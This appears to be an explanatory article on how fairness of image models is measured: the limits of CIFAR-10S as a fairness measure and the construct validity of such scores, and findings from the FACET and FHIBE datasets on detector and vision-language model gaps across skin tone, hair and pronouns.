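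Counterfactual pairing nearly eliminated differences in prediction between an image and its counterfactual, but it did not make the groups more equal. The paper also concludes that the method made group fairness worse, though this is less certain. On CIFAR-10B, the method's equalized-odds difference was 5.8 points higher than with plain training, and its standard deviation over four training runs was 7.6 points.

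The evidence for the explanation is stronger. When the researchers switched only the contrast, 41.5% of predictions changed for the network trained with counterfactual pairing, compared with 21.4% for plain training and 11.7% for distillation. Discouraging the network from using noise had apparently made it rely more on contrast. When the researchers edited hair length in 160 CelebA pictures, the corresponding figures were 20.4%, 15.3% and 10.9%.

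Switching a real attribute also takes a lot of work. The researchers used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in 720 CelebA pictures, and five annotators checked the results. The annotators rejected 57% of the edits to women's pictures and 80% of the edits to men's, which left only 230 edited pictures.

The annotators judged the edits using written guidelines based on features such as the jawline, facial hair and hairline. The researchers added makeup to the list, although it is not a sex characteristic, because the editing model tended to remove it from women's faces. What counted as changing only a person's sex therefore depended partly on the guidelines and partly on how the model behaved.

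### Whether a better score means a fairer model

Social scientists use the term "construct" for a concept that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or fairness. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and stress that it is always a matter of degree. They don't discuss CIFAR-10S, but their framework can be used to examine the claim that one model is "fairer on CIFAR-10S" than another.

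| Aspect | Question | Answer for CIFAR-10S scores as a measure of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Only if "fair" means ignoring color |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept? | No, it leaves out disputed labels, justice and harm |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same concept? | Partly, since some methods rank differently on faces |
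| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up other things? | Partly, since accuracy also rises when a network improves in general |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Little evidence about how models treat people |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers expect of the concept? | Yes for reliance on color, which grows with the skew |
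| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Someone may take a good score as proof that a model is safe to use on people |

Agreement with other measures is useful only if those measures are sound. COMPAS scores would probably agree with the scores of other systems that use arrests as labels, but this would not make arrests a good measure of crime. Similarly, if a method does well on both CIFAR-10S and Colored MNIST, the second result adds little evidence about people, because both datasets test reliance on an injected color cue.

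The same scores are much more valid as a measure of how far a model relies on an obvious, known and misleading attribute. The problem arises when a paper presents this measure of reliance as a measure of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many harms come from treating a concept and its measurement as the same thing, and that a system labeled "fair" may escape further scrutiny.

### What the simple setting is good for

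Wang and colleagues offered CIFAR-10S as a way to "distill down the core algorithmic exploration" before moving on to more complex data. They did not claim to measure fairness to people, and wrote that their work did not attempt to settle many of the underlying ethical questions. Leaving out disputed labels and unequal base rates was useful for this purpose because, if a method fails on CIFAR-10S, nobody can blame the annotators or argue that the gap between the groups was justified.

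Plain training fails even in this simple setting, where the group is obvious, every group label is correct, and ignoring color would improve accuracy. The resulting network scores four points lower than one that has only processed grayscale pictures. If networks learn a shortcut that lowers their accuracy on the balanced test, there is little reason to expect them to avoid one that raises their test scores.

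Still, a method that fails on CIFAR-10S may work on data with a milder skew, as oversampling did on CelebA. Before ruling out a method, engineers need to know whether the cause of its failure is also present in their own data.

For adversarial training, there is a good argument that it is, because hiding the group removed useful information both on CIFAR-10S and in the photographs that Meister and colleagues studied. Both teams instead recommend methods that use group information, such as separate classifiers for each group, although these had mixed results in later tests.

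### Testing on photographs of people

Claims about how a model treats people need test data that show people. In 2023, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues at Meta published *FACET*, a test set of 32,000 images of 50,000 people in 52 roles, such as nurse, guitarist and skateboarder. Trained annotators from several world regions drew a box around each person and recorded features such as hair type, age group and gender presentation.

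Three annotators judged each person's skin tone on a ten-point scale. Each could choose several neighboring tones, since lighting changes how skin looks and annotators' own skin tone can affect their judgment. Skin tone is recorded as unknown for 37% of the people. Annotators could also label people as outside the gender binary, but this label applies to only 95 of the 50,000 people, too few to say much about how models treat this group in any particular role.

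The main measure is the difference in recall, the share of people in a given role whom the model identifies correctly. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, identified nurses 12.9 percentage points more often when they looked stereotypically female, and skateboarders 8.8 points more often when they looked stereotypically male.

Gustafson and colleagues also tested a standard person detector, counting a person as found if the detector's box and the annotators' box overlapped by at least 75%. The detector found 85.0% of the people with the lightest skin tone and 80.4% of those with the darkest, a gap that depended strongly on hair.

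| Hair | Three lightest skin tones | Three darkest skin tones | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 87.8% | 77.5% | 10.3 points |
| Dreadlocks | 94.8% | 85.7% | 9.1 points |
| Coily | 87.3% | 80.9% | 6.4 points |
| Curly | 84.7% | 83.7% | 1.0 point |
| Wavy | 85.5% | 84.8% | 0.7 points |
| Straight | 84.8% | 85.6% | −0.8 points |

A result for skin tone alone would hide this pattern. But people with different hair and skin may also differ in pose, lighting or distance from the camera, so the table doesn't show that skin tone causes the gaps.

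Such datasets often have two weaknesses. Their labels record how people appear to others, and their photographs are used without the subjects' consent. Researchers at Sony AI tried to avoid both with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age. They agreed to this use of their pictures and were paid, and they can withdraw at any time and keep the payment.

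Person detectors tested on FHIBE were more accurate for people with darker skin, the opposite of the result on FACET. Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE's detailed labels to look for the cause and found that accuracy depended on pose, contact with other people and how much of the body was visible. For one detector, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant in pictures where many points on the body were visible. This suggests that hidden body parts explain much of the gap, although a real difference is also harder to detect in a smaller set of pictures.

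Knowing why a model is biased can change how a developer fixes it. Face-verification models, which check whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns. Xiang and colleagues traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could therefore make the model less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of women, which would raise privacy concerns.

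Xiang and colleagues found the largest gaps when they combined pronouns, age, ancestry and skin tone, but these gaps are also the hardest to measure. FHIBE has 1,234 such combinations, with a median of nine images each, so one mistake changes the accuracy for a typical combination by 11 percentage points. To identify the best- and worst-served groups, the researchers left out those with fewer than ten people and used a stricter significance test to allow for the many comparisons.

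They also found harms other than gaps in accuracy. When they asked BLIP-2, an older model that answers questions about images, what a person's occupation was, some answers repeated stereotypes, such as "drug dealer" or "prostitute". When they asked what crime a person had committed, which no photograph in the set could reveal, toxic answers were more common for people of African or Asian ancestry. Questions about a grayscale image of a truck cannot test for this kind of insult.

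Getting consent and paying people fairly also has drawbacks. Sony AI paid nearly $308,500 for the 28,703 images it collected, of which it kept about a third, and around $450,000 more for quality checks, legal work and a data platform. FHIBE is less visually varied than collections from the web, because its subjects tend to stand near the center and close to the camera. Higher pay for people from groups that were hard to recruit may also have encouraged some participants to submit pictures of others. The researchers removed 3,848 suspicious images, then manually searched for 400 of the remaining people and found pictures of 14 online.
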